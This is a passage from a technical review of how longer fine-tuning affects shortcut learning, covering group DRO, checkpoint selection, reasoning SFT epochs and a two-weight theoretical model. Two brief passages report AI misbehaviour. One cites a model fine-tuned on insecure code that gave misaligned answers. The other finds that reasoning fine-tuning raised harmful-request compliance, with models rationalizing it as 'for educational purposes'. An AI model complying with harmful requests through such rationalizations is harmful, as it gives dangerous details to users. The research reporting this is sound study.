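The case for stopping early comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They divided each dataset into groups by label and surface feature and measured worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. For MNLI, they used the six groups based on label and negation that Izmailov and colleagues later adopted.

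They also used two image datasets. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, and only 56 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, to which a rare group contributes little. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

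$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. In practice, the training program keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high.

The table gives worst-group accuracy on the training data, then on the test data. The MNLI model is BERT, and the image model is ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

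| Dataset | Epochs | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 3 | 78.6 / 66.0 | 83.3 / 77.7 |
| MNLI | 20 | 99.9 / 65.7 | 99.0 / 66.4 |
| Waterbirds | 1 | 7.1 / 6.7 | 74.2 / 86.0 |
| Waterbirds | 300 | 100.0 / 60.0 | 100.0 / 76.9 |
| CelebA | 1 | 14.2 / 25.0 | 85.1 / 88.3 |
| CelebA | 50 | 99.9 / 41.1 | 100.0 / 41.1 |

With ordinary training on MNLI, the extra 17 epochs raised worst-group accuracy by 21 points on the training data but did not change it on the test data. BERT had memorised the remaining exceptions one by one without learning anything from them that helped with new sentences. Average test accuracy barely changed, from 82.8% to 82.5%, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have had no reason to prefer either model.

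Group DRO did much better than ordinary training on MNLI after three epochs, but lost nearly all of its advantage by the twentieth. Once a model fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in every group, so the method has no high-loss group left to emphasise. Stopping early prevents this. A strong penalty on large weights can also prevent it, and with one, group DRO reached worst-group accuracies of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalty strengths for BERT, but none helped.

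Stopping ordinary training early made no difference on MNLI and lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, which was 6.7% after one epoch and 60.0% after 300. One epoch of Waterbirds is only about 38 steps, and by then the model seems to have learned little beyond the background. A strong weight penalty also hurt ordinary training on both image datasets.

Sampling every group equally often is a simpler way to help rare groups, but it didn't work on MNLI. With the best settings for each method, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with equal sampling, 66.4% with ordinary training and 77.7% with group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that equal sampling put too much emphasis on the rarest group and too little on the others.

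### Using the errors of a first model

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, a practical drawback that Nguyen (2022) points out in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*. *Just Train Twice* avoids this requirement by using a first model's errors to find examples from groups on which the model performs poorly. It then trains a second model on the full dataset with extra copies of those examples.

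One of its two text datasets was MNLI. The other was CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, in which mentions of groups such as Muslims or women are associated with the label. The same settings worked best on both: two epochs for the first BERT, six copies of each error, and up to five epochs for the second BERT. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy:

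| | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.4 / 67.9 | 92.6 / 57.4 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 78.6 / 72.6 | 91.1 / 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 81.4 / 77.7 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

On MNLI, the worst group was neutral pairs with a negation word, which made up only 2.2% of the first model's errors. The method probably works despite this because the copied errors make negation a weaker clue. The published error rates imply that the share of contradictions among pairs with a negation word falls from 76% to about 53% when each error appears six times. The copies also make up roughly 72% of the new training set. Many are probably mislabelled or difficult, which may be why average accuracy fell by almost four points.

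The first MNLI model was less like an early checkpoint of an ordinary run than its two epochs of training suggest. It got about 30% of its training examples wrong, whereas Sagawa and colleagues' BERT got 8.5% wrong after three epochs. This is probably because the first model was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, while the other models used AdamW, the usual optimizer for BERT. It was a weak model, and its errors were useful for much the same reason as those of the weak models Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used.

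On CivilComments, the first model had learned almost nothing and labeled nearly every comment non-toxic. Judging by the published figures, it missed about 96% of the toxic comments about each demographic group and got around 99% of the non-toxic ones right. Adding copies of the examples it got wrong therefore mostly meant adding toxic comments. The researchers note that balancing the two labels does about as well as group DRO on this dataset. This result is thus poor evidence that models learn a heuristic about demographic groups early.

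The method also depends on how long the first stage runs. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) notes that it can fail if the first model overfits, because a model that has memorised the training set misclassifies few examples to duplicate. On Waterbirds, a first stage of 40 to 60 epochs worked well, but worst-group accuracy fell when it was much shorter or longer.

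### What conflicts with longer training

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing different training objectives. Tu, Bandel and their colleagues found gains from longer ordinary training, while early stopping helped group DRO. Under ordinary training, worst-group accuracy on MNLI was 66.0% after three epochs and 65.7% after 20, and Izmailov and colleagues got 67.5% after ten. With a standard error of about 1.6 points, these figures are no evidence that longer ordinary training helps or hurts.

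The negation results conflict with Tu and colleagues' view that repetition lets a pre-trained model learn from very few counterexamples. Sagawa and colleagues trained on only half of MNLI, but that half contained about 3,500 apparent counterexamples to the negation heuristic, nearly five times as many as Tu and colleagues found for full word overlap in the whole training set. BERT was trained on each of them 20 times and fitted almost all of them but did no better on new ones, so repetition is not enough by itself.

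One possible reason is that the word-overlap counterexamples in HANS have more in common than the negation counterexamples do. A model that learns to check who did what to whom can solve every pair in which subject and object swap places. A negated sentence can follow from its premise in many unrelated ways, so learning one exception may not help with others.

The two tests also leave different amounts of room for improvement. After three epochs, BERT already gets about two thirds of the worst negation group right when choosing among three labels, but on average it gets only 28% of the general word-overlap counterexamples right when choosing between two. Wrong labels may also limit the negation score, because that test uses ordinary MNLI pairs, while HANS generates its labels from templates. Measuring both heuristics in the same long runs, with RoBERTa as well as BERT, would help separate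 these explanations.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, recommends treating the random seed like any other training setting, which usually means trying several and keeping the one with the best validation score. With the 100 MNLI models, this would have helped a little by avoiding the smaller cluster, which averaged 83.9% on the development set, compared with 84.4% for the larger one. Even the smaller cluster's best model was about 0.2 points below the larger cluster's average. But runs within the larger cluster still differed widely on HANS.

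A more reliable method is to keep a small labelled set of counterexamples and choose the checkpoint that does best on its worst group. In *Just Train Twice*, choosing settings by worst-group validation accuracy instead of average accuracy raised accuracy on the worst group from 62.5% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 40.6% to 81.1% on CelebA. Across the methods in the paper, choosing by average accuracy tended to favour more epochs and weaker regularization.

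The validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 images worked as well as the full set, but with half as many the result dropped to 76.0%. For a text group on which a model scores about 70%, 200 examples give a standard error of about three points. That is precise enough to detect group DRO's decline between epochs 3 and 20, but not to rank two checkpoints that differ by a point. Researchers also need separate examples for the final test, because the best checkpoint's score is inflated on the examples used to pick it.

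This method requires knowing the heuristic in advance. When nobody knows it, comparing finished runs can still show that they work differently. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten models that scored best and the ten that scored worst on word-overlap counterexamples, out of the 100, and attached the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. Two models from the same group could be joined at almost any layer with little loss of accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs. When the models came from different groups, accuracy dropped if the join was in roughly the last quarter of the network.

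The convexity gap can also separate the models using ordinary data, and Juneja and colleagues found that it predicts HANS accuracy even when computed from the training loss. But neither method can show which group is better without some counterexamples, and both need several finished runs. Comparing all pairs of 100 models took 114 GPU-hours, far more compute than scoring each model on a few hundred sentences.

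The counterexamples used to choose a run should cover more than one heuristic. Among the 100 models, those that did best on the grammatical-unit counterexamples tended to be in the cluster that did worst on general word overlap, so choosing a run by either test alone could favour a model that fails the other.

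## Longer fine-tuning of generative language models

The models discussed so far mostly choose between a few labels, but fine-tuning today more often teaches a model to write an answer. The training data consists of prompts with example answers, and each training step raises the probability of the words in an example answer, given the prompt and the preceding words. An artifact in such data can connect any feature of the prompts with any feature of the answers, so researchers may not know what to look for.

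Tulu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, adds "I hope it is correct" to some of its answers. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found the source of this harmless habit in the training data without knowing in advance what they were looking for.

They ran 10,000 of Tulu 3's training examples through another language model and a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activations as a combination of a few features from a large stock. There were about 65,000 features, most of them with a short label such as "mentions of dogs". Jiang and colleagues counted a feature as present in a text if any of its words activated it. They then measured how strongly each pair of features *i* and *j* went together, using a normalized form of the pointwise mutual information that Gururangan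 and colleagues had used for words and labels:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{1}{-\log p(i,j)}\,\log\frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}.$$

This measure is 1 if the two features always occur together and 0 if they are independent. Many high values are unsurprising (for example, questions about dogs get answers about dogs), so the researchers kept only pairs whose labels had little to do with each other. Some of these pairs linked features for maths, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts to a feature for "hope" in the answers. The examples behind these pairs were maths problems whose answers contained the phrase. A language model that searched the same data for correlations did not find this one.

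Jiang and colleagues then picked out five prompt features that might trigger the phrase and gave Tulu 3 new prompts that varied them. Problems with several parts and a named character triggered it, even in some coding prompts. Prompts with neither feature triggered it less often. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta fine-tuned from the same base model, never used the phrase. The phrase seems to come from a formatting instruction to the model that wrote the maths answers, much as some of SNLI's artifacts probably came from the instructions to crowd workers. Jiang and colleagues tested only the finished model, so their results don't show when Tulu 3 learned the phrase or whether more epochs would have confined it to maths.

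### A shortcut from a fixed prompt

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tracked a model's use of a shortcut during training. They were testing the common view that supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) makes models memorize, while reinforcement learning (training on rewards for the model's own answers) makes them generalize. They suspected that models memorize because the instructions in their training prompts never change.

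Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 15 epochs on 3,981 Sokoban moves or 10,000 card problems. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid, and the training prompts always called the four moves Up, Down, Left and Right. In the card problems, the model had to combine four playing cards into a formula that equals 24, and the prompt always said that jacks, queens and kings count as 10. After training, the researchers changed the instructions, for example to say that 1 means up or that face cards count as 5.

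A model could score low on these prompts because it ignored the new instructions or because they confused it. To distinguish these, Lin and colleagues added a test with the new instructions but the old scoring, so "Up" counted as correct even though the prompt asked for "1". Like the wrong digits in Utama and colleagues' experiment, this test detects the shortcut directly. The table gives success rates in percent for models trained without written-out reasoning.

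| Task and model | Prompts in training | Old instructions | New instructions | New instructions, old scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen | fixed | 98 | 0 | 93 |
| Sokoban, Qwen | varied | 91 | 89 | 0 |
| Sokoban, Llama | fixed | 92 | 0 | 90 |
| Sokoban, Llama | varied | 91 | 91 | 0 |
| Cards, Qwen | fixed | 61 | 23 | 1 |
| Cards, Qwen | varied | 78 | 71 | 0 |
| Cards, Llama | fixed | 71 | 0 | 68 |
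| Cards, Llama | varied | 82 | 64 | 0 |

With fixed prompts, three of the four models solved the task nearly as well as before but ignored the new instructions. The varied Sokoban prompts named the moves with four random words in each example and stated what each word meant. The varied card prompts gave face cards several sets of values. These counterexamples almost completely removed the shortcut of ignoring the instructions.

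The order of learning was the reverse of what happens with BERT and word overlap. Success with new instructions rose briefly at the start of training, then usually fell to near zero. In Sokoban, most early answers used the move names the prompt asked for, but this share soon fell sharply. A likely reason is that these models could already follow instructions before fine-tuning, but the training loss did not penalize them for ignoring instructions, because every training prompt had the same ones.

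Stopping early wouldn't have helped much. Lin and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average score across the old instructions, the new instructions and some harder puzzles. For Sokoban with fixed prompts, that checkpoint scored zero on every set of new instructions. An earlier checkpoint that did reasonably well on both old and new instructions would have had a higher average, so they would have reported it instead.

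Training on example answers with written-out reasoning also weakened the shortcut. With fixed prompts, it raised Qwen's success on the new card values from 23% to 90%. In Sokoban, it raised success from zero to 80% when numbers stood for the moves, but only to 22% when arbitrary symbols did. When the prompts were also varied, Qwen scored at least 97% on all three sets of new move names. Removing the shortcut with varied prompts alone didn't make Qwen better at planning. It solved 33% of the harder Sokoban puzzles, which had two boxes, compared with 35% after training on fixed prompts.

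### Artifacts without counterexamples

Selecting training data can also leave an artifact in every example. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on financial advice from Reddit that leaned politically right, and the model's answers on unrelated political topics moved right as well. They compare this with an experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which a model fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws gave misaligned answers about subjects such as ethics and history. The model did not give such answers when the same code came with an educational purpose.

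According to Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, every example teaches both the task and the slant, so training cannot separate them. To reduce the slant, they fine-tune the model once, find the strongest direction of weight change in each part of the network that training modified, and fine-tune again from the start while blocking changes along those directions. This cut the political drift by more than half and, slightly surprisingly, improved the financial advice. They don't report how the slant developed during training, but more passes over the same data would not have supplied the missing counterexamples.

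Shin, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning*, studied models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. After each epoch, they measured the shortcut of answering from the text alone. Before training, they removed every question that the original model got right three times in a row without the video. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining 57,000 questions for up to ten epochs.

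Its accuracy without the video was already far above chance after the first epoch and stayed there. Over training, it rose from 19.3% to 49.8%, while accuracy with the video rose from 49.1% to 89.6%. The same thing happened with six other models, and 1,000 training questions were enough to produce it. The filtering had pushed the original model's score below chance, which explains some of the rise but not a score far above chance.

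On a different set of videos and questions, accuracy without the video rose from 21.3% to 38.3%, while accuracy with the video stayed at 61.1%. Shin and colleagues conclude that the shortcut had replaced some of the information the model previously took from the video. That is plausible, but a model that can guess from the text may still use the video when it has one, just as RoBERTa could use the premise even though the hypothesis often revealed the label. A stronger test would keep the question and swap the video so that the correct answer changes.

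Of these studies, only the one by Lin and colleagues tracks a known artifact through the fine-tuning of a generative model. Shin and colleagues track an artifact's effect across epochs but don't identify the wording that reveals the answers. The shortcut did not fade with longer training in either study.

### Falling and recovering scores

Much of the evidence for training generative models longer comes from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Studies of these models measure whether training on one subject improves performance on others, not whether a particular heuristic disappears. A model trained on maths could get better at coding and keep all its heuristics, or it could lose a heuristic that the coding test doesn't cover, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether longer training removes heuristics learned from artifacts.

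Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned models on Math-CoT-20k, a set of 20,480 maths problems with solutions generated by Qwen3-32B. They kept only solutions with correct final answers. Training Qwen3-14B-Base for one epoch reproduced the weak transfer that others had reported. The model improved a lot at maths but only a little at coding and science, and it got worse at following instructions and at open-ended chat.

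They then trained for eight epochs, or 640 steps, and tested the model along the way. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| Test | Before | Step 20 | Step 80 (1 epoch) | Step 640 (8 epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 77.8 | 68.2 | 91.3 | 95.1 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5 | 14.8 | 43.3 | 55.1 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8 | 28.3 | 49.0 | 63.3 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 61.8 | 37.8 | 71.2 | 74.4 |
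| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2 | 36.1 | 59.6 | 68.9 |

Every score fell to its lowest point a quarter of the way through the first epoch, then rose past its starting point. By the end of that epoch, only instruction following was still below where it started. The later epochs mostly added to gains that had already begun.

Transfer depends on the learning rate as well as the number of epochs. With a fifth of the usual learning rate, two epochs left the model at 38.2% on coding, 40.1% on science and 41.6% on following instructions, about as weak as the transfer others had found. The model's weights need to change enough in total, and one epoch may or may not be enough for that.

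Response length helps to explain the fall. At step 20, the average answer to a broad-knowledge question was about 27,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), compared with fewer than 900 before training and about 4,000 at the end. Answers were limited to 32,768 tokens, so many were probably cut off. The model had learned to write at length before it learned to reach a conclusion. As with a heuristic, it picked up a surface feature of the training data first, but length isn't an artifact here, because long reasoning is part of what the examples were meant to teach.

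How far the scores fall depends on the learning-rate schedule. In a 16-epoch run with the same maximum rate, coding accuracy stayed at or above 35.9% at every checkpoint that Ren and colleagues tested, though instruction following still fell to 41.4%. With a constant rate, instruction following fell to 40.3% but recovered to 65.5% after four epochs, so a falling learning rate can't be the only cause of this recovery.

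### Which models and data recover

Weaker models benefited less. Qwen3-8B fell from 29.1% to 22.7% on coding and then rose to only 31.0%, although its science score rose from 37.5% to 48.5%. The smallest Qwen3 model tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every test. Size doesn't fully predict the benefit, since InternLM2.5-20B also improved on coding and science, but its instruction-following score ended four points below where it started.

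The training data mattered just as much. Ren and colleagues replaced the solutions with human-written ones for the same problems. These solutions were short and often skipped steps. Qwen3-14B's coding accuracy dropped to 6.5% after half an epoch and had recovered only to 20.4% after eight epochs, far below the original 37.5%.

Training on the good solutions without their long reasoning caused hardly any fall, but coding and science improved less, ending at 40.3% and 48.3%. Instruction following ended at 71.7%, higher than with the reasoning included. Training on reasoning about Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, raised coding to 43.8% and science to 53.0%. Countdown contains no science or programming, so the model must have learned something more general from the examples, such as checking a result and trying another approach.

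After training on Math-CoT-20k, all three main models complied more often on a test of harmful requests, and the increase was much smaller when the long reasoning was left out. A typical response began with a warning, justified complying as being "for educational purposes", and then gave the harmful details. Text rules found such rationalizations in 67.3% of responses after training with reasoning, 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before training. The maths problems and final solutions were the same in both versions of the training data, so the reasoning itself seems to be responsible.

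### Repeating a small dataset

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared training on many examples with repeated training on fewer examples, keeping the number of steps fixed. They trained Olmo3-7B for 51,200 steps of one example each and tested it on two sets of competition maths problems and a graduate-level science test. It averaged 17.2% after one pass through 51,200 examples and 38.8% after 32 passes through 1,600. They used the learning rate that worked best for the single pass, which makes the advantage of repetition more convincing.

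This comparison changes both the amount of data and the number of epochs. Another of their experiments shows the effect of epochs alone. It trained Olmo3-7B on maths solutions generated by Qwen3-8B. Each score is the average accuracy of a separately trained model with its own complete learning-rate schedule.

| Number of examples | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 25.4% (8 epochs) | 30.1% (32 epochs) |
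| 1,600 | 22.1% (4 epochs) | 35.5% (16 epochs) |
| 3,200 | 17.3% (2 epochs) | 33.3% (8 epochs) |
| 6,400 | 10.6% (1 epoch) | 24.1% (4 epochs) |

Longer training helped in every row. The gains are large, and unlike those in Bandel and colleagues' comparison, they are all between finished runs.

Much of the improvement may come from the model learning to finish its answers, which can raise its score a lot even if its reasoning barely changes. Olmo3-7B finished about 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit after one epoch, compared with about 89% after 32. Together with the average accuracies, these rates suggest that roughly seven in ten finished answers were correct after one epoch, and fewer than half after 32. The questions that the one-epoch model finished were probably easier, so it wasn't necessarily the better reasoner.

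Another experiment also suggests that the models learned the form of the solutions as much as their content. Kopiczko and colleagues trained one set of models on solutions with correct final answers and another on solutions with wrong ones. After 16 epochs, the models trained on wrong answers did slightly better on the science test (29.3% against 23.4%) and about as well on maths. The wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, which could have made up for their errors. But a classifier has only the label to learn from each example, so repeating wrong labels would do more harm.

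Ren and colleagues also found that repetition helped. With 640 steps and the same batch size, eight passes through about 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on science and 51.7% on coding, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8% and 45.4%. Eight passes through the full 20,000, with batches eight times as large, gave even better results, so more data remains useful if the model also trains on it enough times.

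### When more epochs stop helping

Kopiczko and colleagues recommend stopping once the model can predict nearly every token of its training examples. Olmo3-7B reached that point at around 16 to 32 epochs, and its performance then stayed level. The Qwen3 models got worse with more epochs: with 51,200 total steps, Qwen3-8B fell from a peak of 37.6% at 16 epochs to 30.4% at 128, and Qwen3-4B fell from 29.1% at eight epochs to 12.4% at 128. But the 128-epoch models trained on only 400 examples, compared with 3,200 for Qwen3-8B and 6,400 for Qwen3-4B at their peaks, so the decline could come from too little data as well as too many passes.

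Loss on held-out training-style examples would have been a poor guide to when to stop, because it rose substantially while Olmo3-7B's test scores were improving, much as development loss rose during Tu and colleagues' long runs with classifiers. Repeating 200 examples also caused less forgetting than training for the same number of steps on a larger set seen once, as measured by the drop in accuracy on MMLU, the broad exam-style test.

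Ren and colleagues saw clearer overfitting when they trained Qwen3-14B for 16 epochs at a constant learning rate, twice the usual one. Between the fourth epoch and the last, coding accuracy fell from 51.3% to 30.9%, and instruction following from 63.9% to 49.5%. Even accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition close to the training data, fell from 56.7% to 37.0%. Training for 16 epochs at the usual rate with gradual decay did not cause such drops.

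Another reason to stop fine-tuning early is to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The model then learns from its own attempts, so it needs to produce varied answers, at least some of them correct. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), describes a trade-off in methods that give some words extra weight during fine-tuning. Imitating the examples too closely can concentrate the model's probability on a few answers and leave it little to explore during reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues used only ten steps of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, just enough for their models to start earning rewards.

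Kopiczko and colleagues' results give some support to both sides. The model's predictions became less varied with more epochs, but the share of problems that Olmo3-7B solved in at least one of several attempts rose from 40.1% after one epoch to 73.7% after 32. Longer training therefore gave reinforcement learning more correct answers to build on. For Qwen3-8B, this share peaked at 70.9% with 16 epochs and was 61.4% with 128.

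In *Dory1.0-4B*, Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA fine-tuned a model for nine epochs at a constant learning rate and started reinforcement learning from the last checkpoint. Between the first epoch and the ninth, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 55.0% on the science test and from 60.2% to 75.2% on MATH500. They don't report results of reinforcement learning from an earlier checkpoint, and Lin and colleagues didn't try a later one. A fair comparison would start the same reinforcement learning from several checkpoints of one run, because the checkpoint that scores best before reinforcement learning may not score best afterwards.

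## Why simple features come first, and when more training corrects them

Longer training removed most of a heuristic in some experiments and none of it in others. A model with two weights can produce either result, depending on its training data, and is small enough to analyze completely.

### A model with two weights

The model is a logistic regression. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1, and two features. The shortcut feature $x_s$ is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label in 90% of examples. The intended feature $x_c$ always agrees with the label, but it is small: it equals 0.2 when the label is +1 and −0.2 when it is −1. The size represents how easily a model can pick a feature up. The model adds the two features with weights,

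$$f = w_s x_s + w_c x_c,$$

and predicts the sign of $f$. It gives the correct label the probability $1/(1+e^{-yf})$, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability. With $q$ for the probability of the wrong label and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a step of gradient descent on the whole training set changes each weight by

$$\Delta w = \eta \cdot \text{average of } (q\, y\, x).$$

Both weights start at zero, so $q$ is 0.5 for every example. For the shortcut, $yx$ is +1 in 90% of examples and −1 in 10%, so it averages 0.8, and half of that is 0.4. For the intended feature, $yx$ is always 0.2, and half of that is 0.1. With a learning rate of 1, the weights after one step are 0.4 and 0.1.

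Each feature's effect on the output is its weight times its size, which is 0.4 for the larger feature and 0.02 for the smaller one. Size counts twice because a small feature gets a small weight, which is then multiplied by the feature's small size. On a counterexample the two effects have opposite signs, so the output is 0.38 on the wrong side. The first step therefore makes the model worse on counterexamples, even though the smaller feature is always right.

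The table continues the calculation. The last two columns give the probability of the correct label.

| Steps | Effect of shortcut | Effect of intended feature | Consistent examples | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 60% | 41% |
| 10 | 1.65 | 0.12 | 85% | 18% |
| 100 | 1.75 | 0.71 | 92% | 26% |
| 250 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 95% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1.17 | 2.97 | 98% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 1.10 | 5.44 | 99.9% | 99% |

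The probability the model gives the correct label on counterexamples reaches its lowest point, 15%, after about 24 steps. By then the model gives the correct label a fairly high probability on consistent examples, so each counterexample influences the weights about eight times as much as each consistent example. There are nine consistent examples for every counterexample, so their opposing effects on the shortcut weight nearly cancel, and that weight stops growing at around step 32. Both kinds of example still increase the intended weight, which catches up with the shortcut weight after about 250 steps. The model then gets every counterexample right.

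How long the intended feature takes to catch up depends on its size and on the share of counterexamples. If only 0.1% of examples were counterexamples, it would need roughly 50,000 steps. If the feature were twice as large, at 0.4, it would need only about 60 steps. A model stopped at step 100 would still follow the heuristic in the first case but not in the second.

### The limit of long training

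Soudry and colleagues proved where such a model ends up. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, considered linear models on data that some set of weights classifies perfectly. With logistic loss and a small enough learning rate, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \ \text{ such that } \ y_n\, w\cdot x_n \ge 1 \text{ for every example } n,$$

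where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction $\hat w$ is the largest-margin separator, which leaves the greatest possible distance between the boundary and the nearest training example.

In the two-weight model, the consistent examples require $w_s + 0.2w_c \ge 1$ and the counterexamples require $-w_s + 0.2w_c \ge 1$. Adding the two conditions gives $w_c \ge 5$, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are $w_s = 0$ and $w_c = 5$, so the shortcut gets no weight in this limit. Its actual weight settles at $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ while the intended weight grows without bound. The model therefore keeps using the shortcut, but the intended feature outweighs it.

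An example's influence on the weights shrinks exponentially as the model becomes more confident about it. Late in training, nearly all the influence comes from the examples closest to the decision boundary. The shortcut moves most examples away from the boundary but moves the counterexamples towards it.

The theorem holds for any share of counterexamples above zero, but the weights converge extremely slowly. Their distance from the limiting direction shrinks as $1/\log t$, while the loss shrinks as $1/t$. In the two-weight model, the weights are still 4.5 degrees away after 1,000 steps and 2.3 degrees away after 10,000. Soudry and colleagues point out that a model can therefore keep improving when its training loss is already tiny, and even while its validation loss rises. Tu and colleagues saw this combination in their long runs, though the theorem doesn't show that it has the same cause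 there.

### When the shortcut stays

Longer training doesn't correct the shortcut if the training data contains no counterexamples. When the shortcut agrees with every training label, $yx$ is the same for all examples, so every step changes the two weights in the ratio 5 to 1. The largest-margin separator has the same ratio, so the shortcut contributes 96% of the output however long training lasts. More training only makes the model more confident in its wrong answer on a new counterexample.

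Noise in the intended feature also keeps the model relying on the shortcut. Suppose the intended feature has the wrong sign in 5% of training examples, independently of the shortcut. No weights can then classify every example correctly, so the theorem doesn't apply and the weights converge to finite values. The effects become $\ln 9 \approx 2.20$ for the shortcut and $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$ for the intended feature. The model classifies most new counterexamples correctly, but gives the correct label a probability of only 68%. If the intended feature were wrong in more than 10% of examples, the model would follow the shortcut over the intended feature however long it trained, because the shortcut would predict the training labels better.

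The model can also memorise its counterexamples. Real sentences contain details that occur nowhere else in the training set, such as a rare name, and a large model can use these details to fit an example. We can represent them by giving each training example a private feature of size 1 that is zero for every other example. The largest-margin solution can then fit the counterexamples through the intended feature, which takes one large weight however many counterexamples there are, or through a separate weight on each counterexample's private feature.

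The table gives the solution for training sets with nine consistent examples per counterexample. The weights are scaled so that every training example has an output of 1, where a positive output is correct and a negative output is wrong. A new counterexample has no private weight to raise its output.

| Counterexamples in training | Effect of shortcut | Effect of intended feature | Effect of private feature on a training counterexample | Output on a new counterexample |
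|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 1.48 | −0.48 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The model fits its training data perfectly in all three rows, but in the top row, what it learned from the exception doesn't help it with new ones. The switch comes between five and six counterexamples. If the private features were five times as large, it would come at about 130. The switch depends on the number of counterexamples, whereas the time the intended feature took to catch up depended on their share.

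*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) proves a more general version of this result. It compares the size of the weights needed to fit the counterexamples alone, without the shortcut, with the size needed to fit the whole training set. The largest-margin classifier must keep a substantial shortcut component if fitting the counterexamples alone takes far smaller weights, but only a small one if the two sizes are about equal.

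This may be one reason models can fit a rare group in training and still fail on it at test. It is also consistent with the earlier suggestion that exceptions help more when they have something in common, such as a dependence on word order.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, and shows that the preferred feature then depends on the amount of data. With few examples, a simple rule plus a list of exceptions can be shorter than a complicated rule. The list grows with the data, and eventually the complicated rule becomes the shorter description.

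### Simple functions first

The two-weight model defines a feature's simplicity as its size, but simplicity is harder to define for real networks. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) separates a feature's predictivity, the share of training examples in which it agrees with the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract and use it. In the two-weight model, the shortcut is less predictive than the intended feature (0.9 versus 1) but more available. Predictivity is easy to calculate, but researchers have defined availability in several competing ways, including the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary and the number of parameters a model needs.

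*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that earlier experiments with images found that when two features predict the label equally well, a network usually relies more on the one that a linear classifier can read more easily from the untrained network. In some cases, networks even relied more on a less predictive feature that was linearly related to the label than on a more predictive one that was nonlinearly related.

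Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's early success a linear classifier can explain. Let $F$ be the network's predictions, $L$ the linear classifier's predictions and $Y$ the labels. The mutual information $I(F;Y)$ is the number of bits that the network's predictions provide about the labels, and $I(F;Y\mid L)$ is what they still add once we know the linear classifier's predictions. The part of the success that the linear classifier explains is

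$$\mu_Y(F;L) = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y\mid L).$$

When networks were trained on two-class image tasks and an artificial task, a linear classifier explained nearly all of their success until they became as accurate as it was. On one CIFAR-10 task, the share was 80% at that point, compared with 31% for a random classifier of the same accuracy. The amount explained then stayed about the same, even when training continued until the network fit every training example.

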